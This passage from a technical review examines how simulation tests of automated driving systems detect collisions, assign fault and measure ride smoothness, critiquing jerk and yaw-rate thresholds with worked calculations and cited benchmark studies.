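But these recorders miss most impacts with pedestrians. *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording*, by the German accident reconstruction expert Michael Weyde (2025), reports that a car hitting a lifelike 80 kg dummy never changes speed by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. In one test at 52.6 km/h, the car lost about 5 km/h over a quarter of a second, while the dummy gained 45 km/h. In one real accident, a Volkswagen Touran hit and killed a pedestrian at 100 km/h and lost only about 6 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The car's standard recorder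 saved nothing, and the data came from a second recorder fitted to the same car.

Weyde argues that jerk can help here. In a test at 32 km/h, delta-v stayed far below the trigger, but jerk exceeded 1,000 m/s³. Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (BASt) worked with Weyde on possible new triggers, comparing crash tests with recordings of normal driving in Berlin and 9,535 records from official vehicles, some of which had not crashed. Their analysis suggests using jerk above 500 m/s³ within 4 milliseconds and above 1,200 m/s³ within 10 as a trigger, especially if it appears along several axes at once. For the accident at 100 km/h, Weyde gives the second figure over 30 milliseconds rather than 10. The presentation doesn't include a false-alarm rate for these limits, and BASt calls for more tests.

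These results are the best support for a rule like Txt2Sce's. On data sampled as finely as Weyde's, a limit of 300 m/s³ would have detected the pedestrian impacts described. But Weyde's figures apply to a specified measurement period and come from sensors that take well over 500 readings per second.

BASt and Weyde also consider shorter periods for delta-v, such as 0.5 km/h within 10 milliseconds. Dividing each velocity change by its period shows how similar the various triggers are:

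| Trigger | Purpose | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h within 150 ms | Save an event (US and UN rules) | 14.8 m/s² |
| 0.8 km/h within 20 ms | Set the start time of an event (US and UN rules) | 11.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 km/h within 10 ms | Detect pedestrian impacts (BASt and Weyde) | 13.9 m/s² |

All of these limits are above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), which is about the hardest an ordinary car can brake on a dry road. The tyres can't slow the car that fast, so something else must have. The 10-millisecond version classifies both worked examples correctly. The pedestrian impact takes 1.7 km/h off the car's speed in one step, well over the limit of 0.5 km/h, while the emergency stop takes off only 0.3 km/h. With a 50-millisecond step, however, the pedestrian impact averages 9.5 m/s², which strong brakes could also produce, so no rule based on deceleration alone can confidently tell the two apart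 at that step size.

The European Commission's priorities for the next revision of the event data recorder rules, listed in UNECE's *Input for EDR Step 3 topics*, include adjusted delta-v limits and new jerk-based triggers for impacts with pedestrians and minor crashes between vehicles. In the long term, the Commission also wants to explore using the driving system's own collision detection as a trigger in automated vehicles.

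Heavy vehicles need separate treatment because they lose little speed in a collision with a pedestrian. A 12-tonne bus that hits the same 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s slows by 0.06 m/s, which gives a jerk of 25 m/s³ at a 50-millisecond time step. The UN recorder rules for buses and trucks contain no representative delta-v threshold, and the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a proposal that would let manufacturers set their own.

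### When the log has no geometry

In a simulator, a jerk threshold is rarely the best test for a collision. The simulator has the position and size of every road user, so it can check directly whether two of them overlap, as *ICSFuzz* (2024) does with the vehicles' bounding boxes. Jerk is useful when a log contains only the car's own motion, as with many recordings from real vehicles or logs of old tests that nobody can rerun. The catalogue entry on longitudinal jerk rates it as poorly suited to use during a drive but well suited to analysis afterwards.

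Even then, a threshold works better for finding possible collisions than for confirming them. According to Geotab's *collision detect guide*, the company's tracking devices for vehicle fleets flag any acceleration above 1.5 g as a possible collision and collect detailed readings from one second before to one second after it. A detection model then assesses the event. A tester with a large set of old logs could likewise use a low threshold to find suspicious moments, then check whether the car kept its new speed, changed direction or stopped. With a 50-millisecond step, though, a threshold low enough to detect the pedestrian collision in the example would also flag many emergency stops.

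## How else is a collision detected, and when is it the vehicle's fault?

A test program can detect a collision by reading the simulator's contact sensor or calculating whether two objects overlap, instead of relying on jerk. Both methods sometimes give wrong results, and even a real collision may have a cause unrelated to the ADS.

### Contact sensors

In CARLA, vehicles and pedestrians have simplified collision shapes. When two shapes meet, the physics engine calculates how they push each other apart, and a collision sensor on the ego vehicle reports the other object and the strength of the impact. The sensor can register a collision even when the car loses little speed, so it can detect an impact with a pedestrian that a jerk threshold would miss.

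The test program still needs a rule for which contacts count as collisions. According to CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*, an early benchmark counted only impacts above a threshold, and it counted a continuing contact again only after a set number of frames. Without that frame requirement, one long scrape along a wall could count as dozens of collisions.

A contact sensor also depends on correct collision shapes. A user noticed that a new Mustang model in CARLA registered no collisions. CARLA's *We are releasing a patch fixing some of the issues of 0.8.3* (2018) explains that the developers had not enabled collisions for it. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020) describes a later fix for a problem that let wheels sink into solid objects. Such errors are hard to spot because a run with an undetected collision looks like a safe one.

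### Overlapping boxes

A test program can also detect a collision by checking whether two cars' bounding boxes overlap. A bounding box fits tightly around an object and turns with it. Seen from above, each box is a rectangle, and the separating-axis test determines whether the two rectangles overlap. If they are apart, a straight line fits between them, and at least one such line runs parallel to a side of one of the rectangles. The program therefore has to check only four directions, the length and width of each car.

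Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, give the formulas. For each direction u, the program takes these steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two centres along u, written |d · u|.
2. Calculate how far each car extends from its centre along u. A car with half-length a, half-width b and unit vectors $e^x$ and $e^y$ along its length and width extends $r = a\,|e^x \cdot u| + b\,|e^y \cdot u|$.
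3. Subtract the distance from the two extents: $\delta_u = r_1 + r_2 - |d \cdot u|$.

If δ is negative in any direction, the cars are apart. If it is positive in all four, they overlap.

In this example, two cars are each 4 m long and 2 m wide. The ego vehicle points along the x-axis. The other car's centre is 3 m ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and 2 m to its right, and the car points 45° to the left.

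| Direction | Sum of extents (m) | Distance between centres (m) | δ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's length | 4.12 | 3.00 | 1.12 |
| Ego vehicle's width | 3.12 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| Other car's length | 4.12 | 0.71 | 3.41 |
| Other car's width | 3.12 | 3.54 | −0.41 |

Only the last direction shows that the cars are 41 cm apart. Lu and colleagues describe checking only the ego vehicle's two directions, which would wrongly report a collision here. Their check gives the same result as checking all the directions when the cars are parallel, but they also use it at intersections, where cars often meet at an angle. They classify each collision by the direction with the smallest δ, which shows whether the contact was at the front, the rear or a side.

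The test checks for overlap only at the moments in the log. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a driving model, scores some of the model's planned paths at only two moments per second. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 7.5 m between those moments, more than its own length, so it could drive through a pedestrian without their boxes overlapping at either moment.

### Collisions that the sensor misses

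*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, August 2024) tests CARLA's contact sensor by looking for runs in which two boxes overlap but the sensor reports nothing. Boxes count as overlapping when the volume they share, divided by the total volume they occupy, reaches a set threshold.

The tool starts from scenarios that are certain to end in a collision, such as a car at 20 m/s running into one at 10 m/s. It then changes the ego vehicle's angle, speed and distance from the other road user in small steps. In 36 hours on CARLA 0.9.13, it found 473 ignored collisions of 10 types. Fu and colleagues added the same check to DriveFuzz, which found 12 ignored collisions of 3 types. A version of their own tool that started from collision-free scenarios found 148, and one that made random changes found 65.

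These totals compare search methods and don't show how often the sensor fails in ordinary testing. DriveFuzz's results come closer to showing this, since it searched for failures of the driving system. Each of its three types made up between 1% and 3% of the scenarios it generated.

In six of the ten types, the car only grazed the other road user. In three others it also knocked some of them down, and in the last it sent a bicycle flying. Glancing contacts were the easiest to miss. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the sensor missed about 3% of the collisions in which the car drove straight ahead, but 27% and 40% at the sharpest angles to either side. (The rates printed for lane changes and intersections are identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error.)

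The box test is also least reliable for glancing contacts, because the corners of two boxes can overlap while the cars don't touch. Some of the 473 cases could therefore be errors in the check. But such errors can't explain the toppled pedestrians or the flying bicycle, and Fu and colleagues report that CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases.

The developers fixed some of the problems quickly. One also received an entry in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, probably the one described in Tenable's *CVE-2024-33903*. According to this entry, the sensor mishandles some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles in CARLA versions up to 0.9.15.2. The fault was therefore still present after version 0.9.14, which CARLA (2022) released well before Fu and colleagues published their tests of 0.9.13. The entry links to a proposed code change but doesn't mention collisions between cars,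 which account for five of the ten types. CARLA's *Releases* lists a later version, 0.9.16. Before anyone relies on its sensor, it would be sensible to stage a few of these collisions and check whether the sensor reports them.

### Boxes that overlap when nothing touches

Real cars have rounded corners, so the corners of a bounding box stick out beyond the bodywork, by about 21 cm if the corner radius is 0.5 m. Two cars passing corner to corner can therefore be about 40 cm apart when their boxes first touch. A program that ignores height will also report a collision when one car crosses a bridge while another drives underneath.

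A higher overlap threshold removes some of these false alarms, but it can miss collisions with small road users. A pedestrian's box might be 0.5 m wide and deep and 1.8 m tall. Even if it lies entirely within the outline of a car 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, the overlap is only about 3% of the boxes' combined volume, so a 5% threshold would miss every such pedestrian. Rounding the corners of the boxes is a better remedy, and *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this. A tester can also run the contact sensor and the box test together and replay only the runs in which they disagree.

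### Near misses

A drive can be dangerous without contact. The simplest check is a minimum distance between boxes. Another is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. For one car following another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car at 10 m/s that is 10 m behind one at 5 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds.

Time-to-collision (TTC) and distance limits detect different dangers. A car driving 2 m behind another at the same high speed has an infinite TTC, although it could crash if the car ahead brakes at all. A car passing half a metre from a row of parked cars may be driving normally, but a one-metre distance limit would flag it. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020) addresses this by making the safe distance depend on current speeds, and it counts a violation only when the ego vehicle's own actions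 bring it too close.

TTC thresholds depend on their purpose. Zhang and colleagues count an interaction as risky below 0.5 seconds, and Guo and colleagues give a limit of 1 second for scoring a planned path. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, use 3 seconds at intersections, together with a distance of 1 m, to confirm that a planned conflict took place. They judge how the ADS handled the conflict only after confirming it. A run in which the other car arrived too late provides little evidence about the ADS, even if nothing went wrong.

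### Who hit whom

A plain collision check flags a run even when another car hits the ego vehicle while it waits at a red light. This is a particular problem in tests that replay recorded traffic, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind may hit it.

*NAVSIM* (2024) presents a widely used benchmark of this kind. It counts a collision against the ego vehicle when its front hits something, when it hits a stationary object, or when something touches its side while it is at an intersection or across several lanes. It ignores collisions from behind and those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still. The result enters the score for each scene:

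$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise, so hitting a pedestrian when at fault reduces the whole score to zero and hitting a traffic cone halves it. DAC shows whether the car stayed on the drivable area, TTC whether its time to collision stayed above the 1-second limit, EP how much progress it made, and C whether it met the comfort limits. *ReactDrive* (2026) still used this score in November 2026, and Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version of its successor for Autoware.

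*NAVSIM* acknowledges that exempting collisions from behind gives little importance to the traffic behind the car. An ADS that brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end crash can therefore keep a perfect collision score.

Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to the surrounding vehicles instead, to test whether traffic simulation models make drivers respond sensibly when an automated car departs from its recorded path. They apply the rule only to the first moment of contact between each vehicle and the automated car. They exclude the collision if the surrounding vehicle was moving slower than 0.05 m/s or if the automated car was behind it, which they test with an angle of 150°. Otherwise, the surrounding vehicle is at fault if it had left the road, if its front bumper hit the automated car, or if the automated car had stopped.

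They selected 2,636 scenarios in which the automated car's new path would probably cause a conflict. When the other vehicles followed their recordings, at least one collided with the automated car in 83% of the scenarios. The recorded traffic averaged 0.98 at-fault collisions per scenario. The best traffic model reduced this to 0.14, or about one collision for every seven scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, but the result shows that even good simulated traffic can cause crashes that a tester might attribute to the ADS.

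Rules based on the point of contact are easy to automate, but they identify who hit whom rather than who caused the crash. If another car cuts in too late for the ego vehicle to stop, the ego vehicle's front makes contact, so NAVSIM counts the collision against the ego vehicle. To judge such a case, a tester needs to know whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash.

### Could a careful driver have avoided it?

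In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (ISSRE 2026), Tran, Riviere and colleagues use a simulated reference driver to decide when a collision is the vehicle's fault. They take the driver from a safety standard of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association and run it through the same scenario as the autonomous driving system (ADS). If the reference driver avoids a collision, they class the scenario as avoidable and count a crash there as a failure of the ADS.

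The reference driver notices an oncoming car when it first enters the ego vehicle's side of the road during a U-turn, or the ego vehicle's lane during a swerve. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Its deceleration then rises steadily to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. The reference driver never steers to avoid a crash. From an initial speed v, its stopping distance works out as

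$$s = 1.75\,v - \frac{7.6 \cdot 0.6^2}{6} + \frac{(v - 2.28)^2}{2 \cdot 7.6}$$

which gives 10 m at 20 km/h and 24 m at 40 km/h. The braking has a jerk of about −13 m/s³, so Txt2Sce's smoothness check would flag the very manoeuvre that prevents the crash.

For one U-turn scenario, with the ego vehicle at 20 km/h and the oncoming car at 10 km/h, the reference driver crashes if the turn begins 15 m away but not if it begins 16 m away. Tran and colleagues chose test scenarios just on the avoidable side of such boundaries. They tested a 2025 version of Autoware in the simulator AWSIM-Labs and six learned driving agents in CARLA. They also tested Autoware with a safety shield, a separate program that triggers emergency braking when the estimated TTC falls below 2 seconds. The systems crashed in 176 of 426 runs, or 41%. Counting the individual runs gives this breakdown:

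| System | Ego speed (km/h) | Crashes in U-turn runs | Crashes in swerve runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 14 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Autoware | 20–40 | 9 of 60 | 39 of 54 |
| Autoware with shield | 14–40 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 72 |
| InterFuser | 14 | 6 of 12 | 17 of 18 |
| LAV | 14 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| TransFuser | 14 | 1 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Latent TransFuser | 14 | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
| Late Fusion | 14 | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |
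| Geometric Fusion | 14 | 6 of 12 | 18 of 18 |

(The shielded U-turn runs covered only 20–40 km/h and the lane where plain Autoware had crashed.)

In every scenario, at least one system avoided a crash in at least one run, which supports the "avoidable" label. In one U-turn crash, Autoware predicted 1.7 seconds before impact that the oncoming car would cross several lanes diagonally and leave the road. It corrected the prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

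A collision check alone would have missed other problems. At 30 km/h, Autoware completed all nine swerve runs against the slower oncoming car without a crash, but the minimum time to collision (TTC) was between 0.01 and 0.17 seconds. At their combined speed of 40 km/h, the cars close about 11 cm in 0.01 seconds.

The "unavoidable" label is less certain, because Tran and colleagues tested no scenarios on that side of the boundary. Steering might prevent some of those crashes. A computer could also react faster than the reference driver. If it started braking after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.15, it would need about 7 m less to stop from 40 km/h. The boundary describes what a careful human could avoid by braking, which is a reasonable minimum standard for an ADS, though an ADS could do better.

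Calò and colleagues earlier defined a crash as avoidable if different settings in the system's path planner would have prevented it. Tran and colleagues point out that this makes the verdict depend on one planner's design and leaves out crashes that no change of settings could have prevented, such as those caused by faulty perception.

### Which collisions should count?

The strongest reason to count every collision is that fault can be manipulated. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that nobody should trust a company's account of who caused its own crashes. In one example, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip, and the company blamed the tow truck for positioning it improperly. A later recall fixed the problem, which in Koopman's view makes it a safety defect. In simulation, too, the developer of an ADS may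 write the rule that excuses the ADS from fault.

Excusing whole types of crash can also remove much of the evidence. In five studies of automated-vehicle crashes that Fu and colleagues surveyed, rear-end collisions made up 47% to 64% of the total. The automated car may have done nothing wrong in many of these, but an unusually high number could be a sign that it brakes in ways other drivers don't expect.

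However, worse driving software can get a better score when every collision is counted. Guo and colleagues compared scores from replayed traffic with results from full CARLA drives for 20 saved versions of each of two variants of their model. They counted every collision in the replays, whoever caused it. Versions with better collision scores tended to drive worse in the full simulation. They attribute this to the replayed vehicles' inability to react. The comparison covers only one family of models, so the effect may differ for others.

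Counting only avoidable crashes also keeps a search for failures from returning many tests that the vehicle cannot pass. Rong and colleagues can steer surrounding traffic so that a collision is almost inevitable. When they raised the time to collision in a staged left-turn conflict from 0 to 2 seconds, the tested driving system succeeded more often. A crash at 0 seconds is much weaker evidence of a software fault than a crash at 2 seconds.

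Testers should record every collision and label it with the point of contact, whether the vehicle was at fault under the fault rule, and whether the reference driver avoided it. Developers can then rank software versions by avoidable crashes and still look for patterns in the rest. Ji and colleagues describe no such labels for Txt2Sce's 179 collisions, so even if all of them were real, we can't tell how many Autoware should have avoided.

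## What do the jerk and yaw-rate intervals measure?

Txt2Sce's smoothness limits are 0 to 0.9 m/s³ for jerk and −10 to 10 °/s for yaw rate. They apply to averages over the preceding second rather than instantaneous values.

### What a one-second average leaves

Each jerk comes from the difference between two successive accelerations, so in a sum of N successive jerks every acceleration between the two ends cancels. The N rows span one second, so

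$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=k-N+1}^{k}\frac{a_i-a_{i-1}}{\Delta t}=\frac{a_k-a_{k-N}}{N\,\Delta t}=\frac{a_k-a_{k-N}}{1\text{ s}}$$

Over one second, the average jerk equals the change in acceleration, and the average yaw rate equals the change in heading. In the invented log of a car braking on a bend, acceleration fell from 0 to −3 m/s² in one second, so the average jerk was −3 m/s³. The oracle's limits therefore allow acceleration to change by at most 0.9 m/s² within a second, and heading by at most 10°.

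What happens in between has no effect. A car whose acceleration jumps by 0.8 m/s² in a single 50-millisecond step passes, even though its jerk is 16 m/s³. A car that takes two seconds to build up an acceleration of 2 m/s² fails, although its jerk is only 1 m/s³.

Ordinary braking often fails as well. If braking builds to 2 m/s² within a second, the average jerk is −2 m/s³. Even if the oracle ignores the sign, a car passes only if it takes at least 2.2 seconds to reach that deceleration. Yet a deceleration of 2 m/s² is not unusual. Eager, Hossain and colleagues (2024), in *City bus seat vibration analysis using 6-axis accelerometer and gyroscope sensors*, put sensors on the seats of 30 city buses and found that 20% of the peaks in forward and backward acceleration exceeded 0.2 g, or about 2 m/s². The "smooth" braking profile in *OSC2Runner* settles at 2.5 m/s², the tool's limit for passenger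 comfort. A car would need at least 2.8 seconds to reach that deceleration within the jerk limit.

A car can also leave the jerk interval at the end of a stop. If it brakes steadily at 1 m/s² until it stands still, its deceleration drops to zero all at once, and the average jerk reaches +1 m/s³. A car that keeps its jerk within ±0.9 m/s³ throughout and eases off before it stops needs at least 7.9 seconds and 55 m to stop from 50 km/h. From the same speed, the reference driver that Tran and colleagues use for judging crashes needs about 17 m from the moment it starts to brake.

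### Signed and absolute jerk

The formula that Ji and colleagues print averages jerk with its sign. With a lower limit of zero, braking would fail the test, and so would practically every complete drive. To pass, a car that had set off would have to keep accelerating until the end of the log, without ever settling at a steady speed or stopping.

Their results suggest they applied some other rule. Of the 1,410 runs the oracle could have judged rough, it passed 267 on smoothness, which would hardly be possible if the cars started and finished at a standstill. A lower limit of zero makes sense only for the magnitude of the jerk, which can't be negative anyway. For a signed quantity, the natural interval is symmetric, like the one for yaw rate. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same figure for a symmetric range, from −0.9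 to 0.9 m/s³, and compares it with the largest absolute jerk on a path.

A program can drop the sign after averaging or before it, or skip the average and take the largest single value. Dropping the sign before averaging produces a different statistic:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=k-N+1}^{k}|j_i|=\frac{\sum_{i=k-N+1}^{k}|a_i-a_{i-1}|}{1\text{ s}}$$

This adds up every rise and fall in acceleration during the second, so ups and downs no longer cancel. The table compares the possible rules, with all values in m/s³:

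| What the car does | Signed average, 0 to 0.9 | Average, then drop the sign, up to 0.9 | Drop the sign, then average, up to 0.9 | Largest absolute value, up to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration rises evenly by 0.8 m/s² in 1 s | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes |
| Acceleration falls evenly by 0.8 m/s² in 1 s | −0.8, fails | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes | 0.8, passes |
| Acceleration rises by 0.5 m/s² in one 50 ms step | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes | 10, fails |
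| Jerk alternates between +5 and −5 every 0.25 s | 0, passes | 0, passes | 5, fails | 5, fails |
| Braking builds evenly to 2 m/s² in 1 s | −2, fails | 2, fails | 2, fails | 2, fails |

In the fourth row, the car lurches back and forth twice a second. Any full second of lurching contains as much positive jerk as negative, so the average jerk is zero. During the first second, the averaging window still includes some steady driving, so the positive and negative jerk may not cancel. If acceleration swings evenly between −0.625 and +0.625 m/s², though, the average stays within ±0.625 m/s³, and the car passes a limit of ±0.9 m/s³ throughout. If the oracle averages absolute jerk instead, the result is 5 m/s³, more than five times the limit.

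A one-second signed average hides any oscillation that repeats a whole number of times per second and weakens those at nearby frequencies. If acceleration oscillates regularly at frequency f, its largest change over one second is |sin(πf)| times the full swing from lowest to highest. This equals the full swing at 0.5 Hz and zero at 1 Hz. In a bus trip that Eager and colleagues analysed, the strongest forward and backward oscillations were at 0.16, 0.4, 0.7, 0.96 and 1.2 Hz. A one-second signed average would reduce the one at 0.96 Hz to about an eighth of its swing.

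### A fixed yaw-rate limit at different speeds

On a curve of radius R, a car at speed v has a yaw rate ω (in radians per second) and a lateral acceleration of

$$\omega=\frac{v}{R},\qquad a_{\text{lat}}=v\,\omega=\frac{v^2}{R}$$

A car that turns at a junction at 5 m/s (18 km/h) with a radius of 10 m has a yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 °/s, nearly three times the limit of 10 °/s. Its lateral acceleration is 2.5 m/s². To stay within the limit, it would have to slow to 1.7 m/s, a brisk walking pace. At any radius, a 90° turn within the limit takes at least nine seconds, while this car needs about three. Every route with a turn at ordinary speed can therefore add to the count of rough rides, however well Autoware steers.

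At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the same limit is very loose. The oracle passes a yaw rate of 10 °/s, which at this speed corresponds to a curve with a radius of 172 m and a lateral acceleration of 5.2 m/s², more than half of g. The last column of this table gives the yaw rate at which lateral acceleration reaches 2 m/s², a value chosen only for illustration.

| Speed (m/s) | Tightest radius within 10 °/s (m) | Lateral acceleration at 10 °/s (m/s²) | Yaw rate at 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration (°/s) |
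|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 0.9 | 22.9 |
| 10 | 57 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 86 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 115 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 172 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The fixed yaw-rate limit and the lateral-acceleration limit agree only at about 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). Below that speed the yaw-rate limit is stricter, and above it more lenient. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), who train simulated drivers to stay within acceleration and jerk limits in *Comfort by Construction*, point out that under lateral limits the range of usable steering shrinks with the square of the speed. From 5 to 30 m/s, the tightest radius allowed by a lateral-acceleration limit grows 36-fold, but under a fixed yaw-rate limit it grows only sixfold. An oracle could avoid this problem by multiplying yaw rate by speed, since both are in the log.

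Averaging yaw rate has the same weakness as averaging signed jerk. Suppose a car at 20 m/s weaves, repeatedly turning left at 15 °/s for half a second and then right at 15 °/s for half a second. Its heading never differs by more than 7.5° from its heading a second earlier, so it passes the yaw-rate check. Yet its lateral acceleration keeps switching between 5.2 m/s² to the left and 5.2 m/s² to the right.

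The yaw-rate interval also doesn't check lateral jerk, which measures how quickly sideways acceleration changes. In simulations by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, drivers without comfort limits exceeded even an "aggressive" human driving style in well over a quarter of time steps, most often in lateral jerk.

Forward jerk in a turn also depends on how it is defined. Txt2Sce calculates it from speed alone, so a car that turns at constant speed has zero forward jerk. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* also subtracts v·ω², because the direction of the car's acceleration rotates with the car. In the junction turn above, this term is 1.25 m/s³, so the car would break a limit of 0.9 m/s³ even at constant speed.

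### Noise, filters and sampling rates

Jerk magnifies small errors in the logged speeds. If each speed in the log has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors in jerk have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{jerk}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}$$

because three speeds enter the calculation with weights 1, −2 and 1, whose squares add up to 6. In the one-second signed average, only the four speeds at the ends of the window remain, and the standard deviation drops to 2σ/Δt divided by one second. The next table applies this to a car at perfectly constant speed whose recorded speed has an error of 1 cm/s. Every value should be zero.

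| Time step | Typical error in jerk (m/s³) | Typical error in the signed average (m/s³) | Average absolute jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 245 | 2.0 | 195 |
| 50 ms | 9.8 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 100 ms | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Averaging absolute jerk detects the lurching car, but noise no longer cancels, so the perfectly steady car fails at all three time steps. Noise can also cause failures with the signed average. With normally distributed errors and a 50-millisecond step, about 2.4% of rows fall outside ±0.9 m/s³, or about 14 rows in a 30-second drive, and one such row is enough to count as a smoothness issue. Recording more often makes these failures more likely.

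Simulator output has no measurement noise unless someone adds it, although rounding in the log has a similar effect. *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz, 2025) finds that plain differences between successive values work well for noiseless simulations but are among the worst choices for real data. For noisy data, it reviews methods such as the Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a polynomial to a short stretch of the signal and differentiates the polynomial.

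Simulated control can still produce spikes, such as the jerk impulses in *OSC2Runner*. Its controller changes commands 20 times per second, so acceleration changes in steps. The tool therefore averages acceleration over one second before calculating jerk. This gives the same values as averaging signed jerk, shifted by half a second. The highest jerk in its hardest stop, +12 m/s³, probably comes from the moment the car came to rest and its deceleration of 12 m/s² dropped to zero.

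Logs of real traffic require more care because isolated spikes in the speed data can inflate jerk. *SevDiff* (2026) uses vehicle tracks from a Chinese expressway, recorded 24 times per second. Only 0.046% of the speed values were isolated spikes, but they implied accelerations of up to 53 m/s². If acceleration was near zero one reading earlier, a jump to 53 m/s² gives a jerk of nearly 1,300 m/s³, over four times Txt2Sce's collision threshold. A Savitzky–Golay filter removed the spikes and changed speeds by only about 1 cm/s on average.

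Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), concluded that speeds need heavier smoothing than positions, and accelerations heavier smoothing than speeds. Their data suggested a smoothing width of about four seconds for acceleration, so a one-second average would probably be too short for jerk calculated from tracks like theirs. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) averages GPS tracks over one second, then still checks for jerk outside ±15 m/s³, which it treats as a sign of bad data.

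Sensors can also drift. Eager and colleagues saw the zero points of both their accelerometer and their gyroscope (which measures turning rate) shift during recordings. A constant offset in acceleration doesn't affect jerk, which depends only on changes in acceleration, but a constant offset in yaw rate remains in the average however long the window is. If a gyroscope reads 2 °/s too high, a measured interval of −10 to 10 °/s corresponds to true yaw rates of −12 to 8 °/s.

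Filtering reduces the peak jerk as well as the noise. Suppose a car's deceleration rises evenly from 0 to 2 m/s² in 0.2 seconds. The true jerk is −10 m/s³, and a log with 20 rows per second shows it correctly. Averaging over half a second reduces the peak magnitude to 4 m/s³, and averaging over a full second reduces it to 2. A log with only two rows per second also shows at most 4. Each value correctly describes the same braking over a different length of time, but the braking would exceed a limit of 5 m/s³ only in the unfiltered log with 20 rows per second.

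A mistake of this kind affected Bench2Drive, a widely used set of driving tests in CARLA. Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from nuPlan, another driving benchmark, which calibrated them on human driving recorded 10 times per second. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's program assumed the same rate for CARLA logs with 20 rows per second, and they report that this doubled the jerk values. Dividing by too long a time step would by itself halve them, so the doubling must depend on some other detail of the program. The program also smoothed over seven rows, a much shorter window than nuPlan's, and confused degrees with radians, which differ by a factor of 57.

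Correcting these errors didn't make the score useful. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second pieces and reports the share that stay within all the limits. Any piece in which the car is stationary passes. Across eight driving models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

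### Planned and executed jerk

An ADS plans several seconds ahead but usually carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. Smooth plans can therefore produce a rough drive if each one starts with a slightly different command from the last.

Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, measured this effect. Their planner is a neural network that looks at a map-like image of the surroundings and outputs accelerations and path curvatures for the next 3.2 seconds, in 64 steps. The simulated car carries out only the first step, and 0.05 seconds later the planner starts again from a new image. They calculate planned jerk from successive accelerations within one plan and executed jerk from the first accelerations of successive plans:

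$$j^{\text{plan}}_i=\frac{a_{i+1}-a_i}{\Delta t},\qquad j^{\text{exec}}_t=\frac{a_1^{(t+1)}-a_1^{(t)}}{\Delta t}$$

Here i counts the steps within a plan and t counts the plans. They average the absolute values.

| Roads | Planned jerk (m/s³) | Executed jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of road used in training | 0.07 | 1.32 |
| Motorways and unfamiliar city streets | 0.06 | 1.19 |

Executed jerk was about 19 times planned jerk on the familiar types of road. Ceresini and colleagues attribute the gap to the planner's sensitivity to small differences between successive images, since it has no memory of earlier images. An average jerk of 1.32 m/s³ means that acceleration changes by only 0.066 m/s² from one command to the next.

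The plans would easily meet a limit of 0.9 m/s³ on average absolute jerk, but many of the drives would exceed it. If the oracle averaged signed jerk instead, many of the small changes would cancel out, and more of the drives could pass. Ceresini and colleagues consider executed jerk below 2.5 m/s³ a good sign of smooth driving.

Their executed jerk still comes from commands rather than from the car's measured motion. A real car responds with some delay and can smooth out small changes, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues judge comfort by the resulting motion.

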